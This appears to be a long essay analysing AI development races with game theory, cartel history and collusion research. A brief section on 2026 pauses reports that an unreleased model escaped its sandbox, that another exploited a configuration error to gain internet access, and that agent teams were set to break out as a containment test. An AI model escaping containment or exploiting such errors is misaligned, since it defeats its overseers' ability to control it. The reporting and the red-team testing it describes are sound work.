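A stag hunt is a game named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each hunter does best by hunting the stag if the others do, and by hunting a hare if they don't. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do.

Enough shared danger can turn the developers' dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose two developers each decide at the start whether to race or hold back, and each one that races has an independent chance of causing a disaster. A lone racer has a 10% chance of a decisive lead, and if both race, each has a 5% chance. A developer that holds back while its rival races earns 2 in the first period, as in the one-round example, and then joins the race. It earns nothing more if its rival wins a decisive lead. If both hold back, each gets 100.

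| Chance that each racing developer causes a disaster | Race while the rival holds back | Hold back while the rival races | Both race | How sure a developer must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 46 | 66 | Racing is better in any case |
| 20% | 95 | 41 | 53 | 70% |
| 30% | 85 | 36 | 42 | 29% |
| 50% | 65 | 26 | 24 | Holding back is better in any case |

At a danger of 10%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 20% and 30% it is a stag hunt, in which a developer does better to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and it needs less confidence as the danger grows. At 50%, a developer does better to hold back even if its rival races.

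In the 20% case, a developer has to be 70% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, and a promise may not be enough to persuade it. Even a developer that intended to race would want its rival to hold back, because its payoff would then be 95 instead of 53, so it would make the same promise as an honest developer. Evidence that the rival is actually holding back, which embedded evaluators could supply, would be more persuasive.

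Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a more detailed model. Safety research raises a threshold at a steady speed, and a risk of disaster appears whenever the more capable developer is above the threshold. Disaster ends both firms' profits. The result depends on four quantities:

- g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed.
- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit.
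- β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit.
- The effective hazard is the disaster risk of a race that starts at the safety threshold, expressed as a constant rate.

If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing indefinitely. If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, it is stable for both firms to race and also stable for both to pace, as in a stag hunt. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

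The middle range of dangers, where the outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other, has a width of (1 − g)β. It widens as each developer's progress hurts its rival more. In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a slight leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it also raced. Both would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone.

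Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. The safe pace is then closer to full speed, so developers have less to gain from racing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the common intuition that a big enough catastrophe will deter a race, arguing that a catastrophe shared by all players cancels out when each compares its options. A developer that holds back doesn't prevent the disaster if a rival is going to cause it anyway.

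How strong this objection is depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. In the table above it does, so a developer that holds back makes disaster less likely even if its rival races. If the chance of disaster is instead the same whether one developer races or both do, racing is always the better response to a racing rival, even when that chance is 90%, so fear alone would not stop the race. An agreement could still hold, because each developer would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. If the chance of disaster were 50%, each would need to be about 32% sure that its rival would hold back.

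*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the ranking of outcomes that produces a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people who favour racing may overestimate its benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If one developer's restraint makes its rival's restraint more likely, restraint is worth more than the table shows.

There is some experimental evidence that people respond in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of a closely related game. A safe move costs money and advances a company by 1, while an unsafe move advances it by 1.5 and adds to its risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader wins a prize.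 Only the leader can suffer the setback, so we can learn about reciprocity and catching up from this kind of experiment, but little about fear of a shared disaster.

### More teams, more information and a larger prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

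A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. This was also the case in the stag-hunt example, where a developer earned nothing more after either a disaster or a rival's decisive lead.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

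s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Teams take less care when there are more of them, when losing bothers them more, or when skill matters less relative to risk-taking. The next table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no capabilities are known | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
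| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and enmity e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. Lower enmity also reduces the danger. For the two fully informed teams in the table, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

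Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. If the leading team can see that a rival is close behind, it takes more risks to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh seem to find the opposite, since in their model pacing is harder to sustain when developers can hide progress.

The difference comes from what the developers can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they cannot use what they learn to enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can respond when a rival speeds up. If they can respond immediately, the threat of a race is enough to sustain pacing whenever mutual pacing leaves both better off than mutual racing. A restraint agreement would benefit most from information on whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace, but information on exactly how close the rival is to winning could make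 matters worse.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of each developer bearing only part of the danger it adds. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main example, three racing developers take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%.

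If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, over 90% of the gap between those two chances of catastrophe disappears. The contest's share depends on the order of removal, and averaging over both orders attributes 65% of the gap to it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest first eliminates 69% of the gap, and the average over both orders is 44%.

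These figures warrant caution because the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make developers race as fast as assumed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be to explain such a race, but does not measure its actual strength.

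In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research speed and keeps it, so developers cannot punish one another later. If one developer slows to the coordinated pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. In an ideal case where every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes that real developers publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing would also inform foreign rivals.

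### The pauses of 2026 as evidence

Developers slowed down several times in 2026 without an agreement. If they did so because the danger threatened their own interests, then at least part of the harm to developers themselves that these models assume is real.

OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). That pause must have ended by September, because OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models again. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments, and they found several unknown flaws. It resumed training on 1 October,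 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

Anthropic had accepted a longer delay earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The delay in pretraining its next model began in the autumn and has not ended. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, reports that no incident triggered this delay and that Anthropic will extend it beyond January if dissatisfied with its progress.

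Pausing while rivals continue costs a developer profit, so these decisions suggest that the developers saw something to gain by it. But a very small fear of ruin would have been enough to justify the shorter pauses. With the same invented profits and a period of one year, a developer that holds back while its rivals race earns 2 a year instead of 6, so an 11-day pause costs it about 0.12. Because it has 54 in later profits to protect, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of ruin by about 0.2 percentage points. A six-week delay would need a reduction of about 0.9 points. Both figures are far below the 15% needed to keep a developer from defecting when it has a 10% chance of a decisive lead.

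OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents. A company whose agents have just escaped has to worry about customers, regulators and legal liability, even if it expects no catastrophe. These are private costs too, but they come from a visible failure and may fade once the company has fixed it. OpenAI used the September pause to strengthen containment, then resumed training. A developer has good reason to make such repairs whatever its rivals do. An agreement is needed for the further slowdown that would make everyone safer but would be too costly for one company to undertake alone.

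Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a wider fear because it did not follow an incident, but its cost is hard to judge. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to a Tech Trenches post. The same post reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds were due to buy the shares that day, which may explain some of the rise, so it is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost Anthropic little.

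The pauses did not leave OpenAI far behind. In November, Zvi's *AI #195* described its new GPT-6.2 Astra as level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capabilities and three points behind on another. This suggests that a lead of a few weeks was not decisive in 2026, which is good news for an agreement. But it also means we can learn little from the pauses about whether a developer would hold back if it thought a few weeks could decide the race. There is also little sign that rivals slowed down in return. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, although it may have trained them before it knew of Anthropic's delay.

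## How past cartels and past agreements to hold back products fared

In the pauses of 2026 each company acted alone, so we can learn little from them about how long an agreement would last. Cartels offer a much longer record. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of private cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. Some studies cover dozens or hundreds of cartels, while others examine a single industry in detail. The survey leaves out OPEC and other state-run cartels, whose aims go beyond profit.

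In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) added their own sample of 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The next table shows it beside the older samples.

| Cartels studied | Legal position | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 | Mostly legal outside the US | 7.3 years |
| 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 | Mostly legal outside the US | 8.3 years |
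| 125 US export associations, 1918–1965 | Legal | 5.3 years (median) |
| 40 Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | Legal, with state support | 10 years |
| US prosecutions, 1950–1969 | Illegal | 7.5 years |
| US prosecutions, 1955–1997 | Illegal | 5.4 years |
| 81 international cartels convicted since 1990 | Illegal | 8.1 years |

Many economists, following Stigler, had expected cartels to collapse much sooner, arguing that members would secretly cut prices. Some did collapse that way. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted eleven months in 1990 before one producer's low prices ended it. But the De Beers diamond cartel lasted about a century before it first broke down.

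Few cartels lasted close to the average time. In the older samples, roughly half the cartels lasted less than five years, and between 12% and 37% lasted ten years or more. Among international cartels of the 1990s, Levenstein and Suslow found one cluster that ended within a year and another, about twice as large, that lasted four to six years. An agreement that survives its first year or two therefore has a fair chance of lasting several more. For comparison, about 62% of the firms that entered US markets between 1963 and 1982 left within five years.

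The end of a cartel is often hard to date. Copper producers formed five cartels between 1888 and 1968, which lasted 2, 4, 6, 4 and 19 years. A researcher could count these as five failures or as one long, interrupted attempt at cooperation. Even the members may not know whether a cartel has ended. When European producers of organic peroxides fell out around 1992, two thought one cartel had ended and another had begun, while a third remembered only a period when the agreement worked badly.

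A cartel can also survive without raising prices, as British officials found when they examined agreements from before the Second World War. A restraint agreement might similarly last for years while its members kept building models as fast as before. Somewhat reassuringly, the more effective cartels lasted longer in two samples, perhaps because their members had more to lose. In an older sample of international cartels, those that pushed prices far above cost lasted 5 years on average, against 3.1 for the rest. In the second sample, the averages were 8 and 2.7 years.

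### What ended them

The reasons for breakdown vary from sample to sample, partly because researchers classified them differently.

| Cause | 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 | 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 | 50 cartels in the case studies | 81 cartels convicted since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or disagreement among members | 33% | 24% | Cheating under 10%, disputes over terms about 25% | Cheating 7% |
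| New entrants or substitute products | 33% | 15% | Just over a third | 9% |
| War, politics and other outside events | 50%, including prosecution | 42% | 15% | None |
| Prosecution | Counted in the row above | 18% | Just over 10% | 81% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because some of those cartels had several causes of failure. In the last two columns, the researchers could not identify a cause for every cartel.

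Secret cheating, the main danger in cartel theory, ended only three of the fifty cartels in the case studies, while disputes over terms ended about four times as many. A cartel that sets shares when demand is strong has to set them again when demand falls or one member grows, and each renegotiation can fail. The most durable cartels had rules that adjusted to ordinary fluctuations without renegotiation.

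This counts against AI agreements more than the average lifetimes count in their favour. Cement and sugar change little over five years, so their producers could leave the terms alone for long periods. A limit on AI development might need revision with every new generation of models, and each revision would favour some developers over others. If renegotiation breaks agreements, an AI agreement may face as much risk in one year as a cement cartel does in several.

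New technology was decisive in ending only four of the 54 international cartels in the first column, those in rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate. This count may understate how often innovation threatens collusion, because the cartels in the samples mostly sold standardised goods, and firms in faster-moving industries may never have tried to form one.

Entry by new producers took longer to undermine cartels. High prices attract outsiders, but a new producer needs time to build a plant. In one sample, a cartel in its tenth year was between 28% and 48% more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. Once outsiders entered, they could gain market share quickly. Chinese producers raised their share of the world vitamin B6 market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and members abandoned the cartel the following year.

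An agreement to divide the world bromine market broke down once one side could no longer punish violations. Dow Chemical in the United States and a group of German producers had divided the market between them before the First World War. Dow kept to the agreement until the war stopped the Germans from exporting, and therefore from retaliating, then began selling in the regions reserved for them. An AI developer with a decisive lead would be in a similar position, because its rivals could not punish it for breaking a restraint agreement.

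Prosecution dominates the last column because that sample includes only convicted cartels. Even in that sample, a member often brought in the authorities. In 17 of the 66 cases that ended with antitrust action, a member had applied for amnesty, which spares the first firm to confess some or all of the penalties.

The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already under investigation over vitamins, gave evidence about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. That cartel no longer raised prices much, because Monsanto had stayed out of it and was growing. Rhône-Poulenc kept quiet about another, still profitable cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members supplied the whole world market. The test in the earlier numerical example would predict this choice.

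### What the durable cartels did differently

Levenstein and Suslow used their sample of 81 cartels to estimate how various features affected a cartel's chance of breaking up in a given year. They separated breakups that authorities caused from "natural deaths", whose causes include cheating, growing competition from outsiders and a member's decision to seek amnesty.

| Feature of the cartel | Yearly risk of natural death, compared with similar cartels without it |
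|---|---|
| Members compensate one another when sales differ from the agreed shares | About one seventh |
| A trade association helps to run the cartel | About one fifth |
| A member does not earn enough to cover its interest payments | About 3.4 times |
| Members have retaliated against a suspected cheat | About 4 times |

The last row conflicts with a natural reading of Green and Porter's model, in which occasional price wars keep a cartel together. All cartels rely on the threat of retaliation, but only 19% of these cartels had retaliated, and those were more likely to break up. However, members often retaliated because they disagreed about the cartel's terms, and that disagreement, rather than the retaliation, may have caused the later breakup.

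In most successful cartels, the members put their effort into monitoring one another. Firms in the European cartonboard market regularly reported their orders and output to a Swiss company, which sent back the combined totals. American sugar refiners used their trade institute as a kind of court, where a firm accused of cheating could show that it was innocent. When a refiner had broken the rules, the others usually ignored the violation or matched it rather than start a price war.

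In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that was selling more than its share had to slow down. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it compensated the producers that had sold too little by buying vitamins from them. Only a third of the cartels had a compensation scheme, and the firms that could agree on one may have trusted each other more to begin with, so the schemes probably helped less than the table suggests. AI developers would also find such a scheme hard to copy, because a developer can't hand back a capability that it gained too soon.

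The same study partly supports the discount-factor test. Firms close to bankruptcy value money now far more than money later, and their presence made a cartel much more likely to collapse. Changes in the market interest rate had no visible effect, which fits the earlier calculation that impatience at ordinary interest rates would rarely break an agreement. A developer that might run out of money before its next funding round could weaken an agreement for the same reason as a manufacturer that can't pay its interest.

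However, the number of members had no measurable effect, although the models predict that every extra firm makes collusion harder. An older study of US prosecutions found the reverse, with 64% of cartels of more than ten members lasting at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that large cartels usually had a trade association to organise them, that very small groups may have managed without an illegal agreement, and that successful cartels let weaker firms survive, which increased the number of firms. The lack of a pattern is therefore weak evidence against the models, but it means that good organisation can make up for a larger membership.

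Cartels also become better organised with practice. Swedish brewers spent about a decade in largely unsuccessful negotiations before they formed a cartel with better controls in 1894. Their next cartel, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years. If an early agreement among AI developers failed, a later one might still succeed, though the brewers had decades to learn.

### Cartels that had nothing to hide

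If governments permitted a restraint agreement, its members could meet openly, publish the terms and hire auditors. The international cartels between the world wars are therefore a closer comparison than modern price-fixers who met in hotels under false pretexts. Members of the interwar cartels generally believed that their contracts were legal, at least outside the United States, but that no court would enforce them. They could exchange information and agree on penalties, but each firm would comply only if it found that worthwhile.

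*Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* (Connor, 2011) reports that most cartels in that period ended because of events such as wars or squabbles over market shares, rather than raids by the authorities. Legality protected cartels from raids but not from these other causes of collapse.

*Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) has the most systematic evidence, drawn from a Finnish government register that opened after the country's first competition law took effect in 1958. Cartels were legal in Finland throughout the study period, 1951 to 1990, except for bid rigging and, from 1964, fixed retail prices. Of 193 manufacturing industries, 134 had at least one known nationwide cartel at some point.

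The register had gaps because firms did not always report when a cartel began or ended. Hyytinen and colleagues filled these gaps with a hidden Markov model. In the model, each industry either has a cartel or does not in a given year, and moves between these two states with certain probabilities. The register sometimes shows which state an industry is in. They estimated the probabilities that best explain the register's entries.

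Hyytinen and colleagues found that a Finnish manufacturing industry with a cartel was very likely to still have one the next year, and that the chance of forming one was moderate and rising. Even a modest rate of formation leads to widespread collusion if few cartels dissolve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year 10% of the industries without a cartel form one and 2% of cartels dissolve. The share of industries with a cartel then settles at 10 / (10 + 2), or 83%, where as many cartels form as dissolve each year. Hyytinen and colleagues estimate that almost every Finnish manufacturing industry had a cartel by the end of the 1980s.

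These cartels had real effects. Industries more likely to have a cartel also had higher margins between price and cost, and their associations fought against stricter rules. But the members had little help from the courts and mostly policed themselves. Some contracts provided for arbitration at the chamber of commerce, and firms seem to have sued over a cartel contract only once, in the early 1980s. Of the 71 cartels whose terms could be examined, 30% had a clause on monitoring and 18% had one on fines. The others may have monitored informally, or their members may have had so little reason to cheat that monitoring was unnecessary.

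Finland's experience shows that agreements among rivals can be common and persistent when the state tolerates them. It is weaker evidence of how long any one agreement lasts, because the main estimates treat a whole industry as a single market, and an industry could still count as cartelized when one agreement replaced another. Finnish manufacturers also gained directly from higher prices every year. AI developers would give up visible profits to reduce the risk of a disaster that might never have happened, and they might find it harder to stay convinced that this was worthwhile.

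### What the record leaves out

Researchers can study only the cartels that left evidence, which distorts the averages in several ways. For example, suppose that 100 cartels form each year, and that half would last one year and half ten years, for an average of 5.5 years. At any moment, 50 short-lived and 500 long-lived cartels exist, so authorities that raid at random will mostly catch long-lived ones. The cartels they catch would have lasted 9.2 years on average if left alone.

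The raids also cut those cartels short. If a raid comes halfway through a cartel's life on average, the recorded duration will be about 4.6 years. This makes the recorded figure too low, while the other bias makes it too high, and nobody knows how well the two cancel out. Authorities also date a cartel from the earliest meeting they can prove, which may come years after the first one.

Like the raids, the Second World War cut short many of the 71 interwar cartels. The average duration for all 71 was still 8.3 years, while the 28 that ended before the war lasted only 3.7 years on average. A researcher who looked only at those 28 would have concluded that cartels were far less durable than they were.

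Legal registers avoid much of this bias, but no sample includes the agreements that rivals discussed and never made. The six-month pause proposed to AI laboratories in 2023 would be missing from such a study because it never started. The record can therefore suggest how long a restraint agreement among developers might last, but not how likely they are to form one.

### Four agreements about the product itself

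A few groups of rivals have agreed to limit what their products could do or when they would release them, which is closer to an AI slowdown than price fixing is. Four such agreements are well known. Two held back a safety improvement, and the other two aimed at safety.

#### American carmakers and smog controls

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing equipment that reduced air pollution from cars. Under a contract they signed in 1955, each company could use the others' patents on this equipment for free. The department also alleged that they had agreed to install new devices only on a date acceptable to all of them.

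The companies hardly needed inspectors, because rivals would have noticed at once if one of them had put a new device on its cars. The patent contract also reduced the reward for developing a device first, since each company had to share what it invented.

By the government's account, the arrangement lasted about 15 years, but outsiders broke part of it sooner. The carmakers had told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964, the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and that approval made controls compulsory for the 1966 models. The carmakers then met the earlier date with their own equipment. The rest of the arrangement ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves without a trial. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, but they had to license the patents free of charge and stop restraining one another's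 work on pollution controls.

This agreement slowed both research and release, as a restraint agreement among AI developers would, but the incentives were very different. Cleaner exhaust cost money and few buyers would pay extra for it, so a company that broke the agreement had little to gain. In the earlier test's terms, d was barely above c, and almost any company would have been patient enough to comply. An AI developer that broke a restraint agreement might win much of the market, so the 15 years are no guide to how long developers would hold back.

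#### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

In July 2021, the European Commission decided that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had colluded over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. Their cars injected AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car with a larger tank could use more AdBlue between refills and so remove more of these gases. The companies agreed on tank sizes, the distance a car should travel between refills and average AdBlue consumption. Each company could then be confident that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required.

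Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen kept track of one another through regular technical meetings at which they exchanged sensitive information. The European Commission found that they colluded for a little over five years, from June 2009 to October 2014. Its inspectors first visited the companies in 2017, so the inspections did not end the collusion, and it is less clear what did. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. BMW and Volkswagen paid €875 million between them.

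This agreement also limited safety, since nitrogen oxides damage the lungs. It is the nearest of the four to a technical limit on AI, because engineers from rival firms capped performance in quantities they could compare, such as litres and kilometres. But the law already set a minimum, and none of the three groups much wanted to exceed it, because staying close to it saved them money and effort.

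#### Japanese carmakers and horsepower

From about 1989, Japan's carmakers limited the stated power of cars sold at home to 280 metric horsepower (about 276 US horsepower). The government was worried about rising road deaths, and the companies reached an informal understanding through their trade association. They published no agreement, so the details come mainly from the association's statements and the motoring press.

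The only regular check was the power figure each company gave for its own cars. The official limit held for about 15 years. In 2004, the association dropped the limit, saying it had found no link between engine power and road deaths. Honda then brought out a 300-horsepower Legend. The limit had never applied to foreign carmakers, so they could already sell more powerful cars in Japan.

Long before then, motoring writers and tuning firms had reported that some cars were much more powerful than their makers stated. The most famous was the Nissan Skyline GT-R, with later versions estimated at well above 300 horsepower. Test results vary with the equipment and the individual car, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the reports are broadly right, the companies kept competing over actual power and limited only the figures they advertised.

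The agreement was meant to improve safety, although it may have done little for it, and it also gave the companies a way out of an expensive contest. It resembles a voluntary AI limit more closely than either emissions case does. Buyers wanted what the companies had promised to restrict, so each company had a real incentive to cheat. AI developers that certified their own compliance could do much the same as the carmakers reportedly did, for instance by publishing test results for a weaker version of the model they used internally.

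#### Vaccine makers and early approval

On 8 September 2020, nine companies working on COVID-19 vaccines published a joint pledge to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a large final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. A US election was two months away, and many people feared that politicians would press for a vaccine before the evidence was ready.

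Regulators could check whether companies kept the pledge, because a company could not sell its vaccine without submitting its trial data. The US Food and Drug Administration had already said what it expected those data to show, and in October it also asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for US authorisation on 20 November and Moderna ten days later, all with results from final-stage trials. No signatory is known to have broken the pledge, and these first applicants had fulfilled it in under three months.

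Outside the agreement, Russia had approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the final-stage trial, and China had already begun giving some vaccines to selected groups. This did not tempt the signatories to follow, because regulators in their main markets would probably have turned them down. Applying early also risked damaging public trust in the company's own vaccine, and perhaps in everyone else's.

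Of the four agreements, the vaccine makers' pledge served safety most clearly and required the least of its members. They did not slow their research, and some were manufacturing doses before they knew whether their vaccine worked. The pledge applied only to release, and it set a condition that each company could meet at its own speed. A promise by AI developers not to release a model before it had passed agreed tests would be similar. Promising to train more slowly would require them to give up part of their position in the race, which the vaccine makers never did.

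## How many AI developers there are and how alike they are

Unlike the vaccine makers, developers that agreed to train more slowly would have to decide how much each one slows, and each would want the others to slow more. Those amounts get harder to agree on as more developers join and as they differ more in size and ability.

Even firms patient enough to keep an agreement have to settle its terms first, and each has to trust all the others. The number of pairs that have to trust each other rises from three with three developers to 21 with seven.

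### Few firms and many

The economist Reinhard Selten looked for the point at which few firms become many in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where Four Are Few and Six Are Many* (1973). The firms in his model choose how much to produce and can sign binding quota agreements, so members can't cheat. But each firm first decides whether to take part, and a firm that stays out can sell more while the members limit their production.

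The next table applies this idea to the earlier hypothetical industry, in which all the firms together could earn 100. In the last column, the members choose their joint output knowing how the outsider will respond.

| Number of firms | Each firm's profit if all agree | Each firm's profit if none agree | Profit of one firm that stays out while the rest agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 25 | 25 |
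| 4 | 25 | 16 | 25 |
| 5 | 20 | 11.1 | 25 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 8.2 | 25 |

With three firms, each does better by joining the agreement. With four, a firm earns the same whether or not it joins. With five or more, each would rather stay out while the others agree. If several firms wait for the others to go first, there may be no agreement.

Different assumptions about demand would move the dividing line. AI developers may have even more reason to stay out than Selten's firms, since an outsider would win customers and also get some of the safety that the members' restraint provides. But the members might refuse to slow down if a capable rival didn't, so an outsider couldn't count on them to restrain themselves without it.

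More firms need not hurt an agreement, because each may gain proportionally more from it. In the same table, an agreement among four firms raises each one's profit by 56%, from 16 to 25, and an agreement among six roughly doubles each one's profit. In a preliminary draft, *On Collusion and the Number of Firms*, Coleff and Rubbini (2025) explain that extra firms usually reduce competitive profits faster than they reduce each firm's share of the collusive profit. In their example, two firms gain 12.5% by colluding and eleven gain 227%. Something similar could be true of AI, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model more teams usually made a race more dangerous, and so more worth avoiding. But Coleff and Rubbini measure how much firms would gain from an agreement and do not consider the difficulty of monitoring and bargaining.

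### What experiments, mergers and cartels add

Economists have tested how the number of firms affects collusion by paying people to play the part of firms. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) compared 19 earlier studies in which groups of two to five identical firms repeatedly chose how much to produce, without talking to each other. On average, only the pairs kept output below the competitive level. In the paper's own experiments, pairs sometimes colluded, groups of three ended up close to the competitive outcome, and groups of four or more never colluded.

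Talking changes this a good deal. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion—The impact of communication in oligopoly experiments*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had groups of different sizes set prices with and without communication. Communication raised profits in groups of every size, and most in medium-sized ones. Players used it to settle conflicts as well as to agree on prices, and they kept colluding after they could no longer communicate. Developers would negotiate a restraint agreement openly, so their situation is closer to this experiment than to those without communication.

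Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, found a similar contrast outside the laboratory. They examined 25 mergers, reviewed between 1990 and 2004, in which the European Commission had seriously discussed tacit collusion and then intervened. The mergers affected 222 markets, and the Commission intervened over tacit collusion in 29 of them, nearly always where two firms of similar size would hold most of the sales. The combined share of the two largest firms and the ratio between their shares were enough to predict 79% of its decisions. In a market where the largest firm had 45%, for example, their model predicted a finding of tacit collusion only if the second had more than 35%.

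These decisions are evidence of what officials feared, but the cartels those officials caught were quite different. Davies and Olczak collected market shares for 41 cartels that the Commission prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The median cartel had five members, and members' shares were often very unequal. Only five cartels had the large, evenly matched pair that worried the Commission in mergers, and 25 would have raised no concern.

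Firms that talk and agree on terms can evidently collude in larger and less equal groups than firms that stay silent, even allowing for the bias in samples of caught cartels. Garrod and Olczak study this contrast in *Explicit vs tacit collusion* (2018), using a model where firms have limited capacity and monitor one another imperfectly, as AI developers would. Huck and colleagues' limit of two or three firms is therefore probably too pessimistic for a restraint agreement.

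### Why unequal firms are harder to hold together

A small firm has more to gain by breaking an agreement, as in the earlier example of a firm with a 20% share, but the threat of punishment may deter a large firm less. *Capacity constraints, mergers and collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2002) analyses the second problem in a model of price-setting firms with limited capacity.

Suppose customers want 100 units and two firms can each supply 60. Under the agreement, each sells 50 at a profit of 1 per unit. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival sells 60. In the price war that follows, it can still earn 40 by charging the full price to the customers its rival cannot supply. The patience threshold is (60 − 50) / (60 − 40), or 0.5.

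If one firm instead has capacity for 90 units and the other for 30, and they divide sales in the same proportion, the larger firm earns 75 under the agreement, 90 if it cheats and 70 in the price war. Its threshold is (90 − 75) / (90 − 70), or 0.75. The small firm's retaliation costs the larger firm very little, so the larger firm has to be much more patient to comply.

Computing power is AI developers' nearest equivalent to production capacity. If a small developer started racing to punish a rival that had three times as many chips, the rival might barely notice.

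Fonseca and Normann tested unequal capacity in an earlier experiment (2008), which Davies and Olczak describe. Groups of two or three firms set prices over at least 30 periods, and every group had the same total capacity. Prices were highest with two equal firms, followed by two firms where one had twice the other's capacity, then three equal firms, and were lowest with three unequal firms. Inequality lowered prices in groups of both sizes, but adding a third firm lowered them more.

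In the model of Compte and colleagues, by contrast, three equal firms should collude more easily than two, because the threshold depends on the largest firm's share of capacity. The experiment doesn't support that prediction, but it does support the more general conclusion that unequal firms find it harder to collude, at least when they can't talk.

A gap in ability between developers may matter as much as a gap in size, because an agreement has to satisfy both a laggard that wants to catch up and a leader that thinks it is about to win.

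### Two, three or seven developers

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind a company can be and still count.

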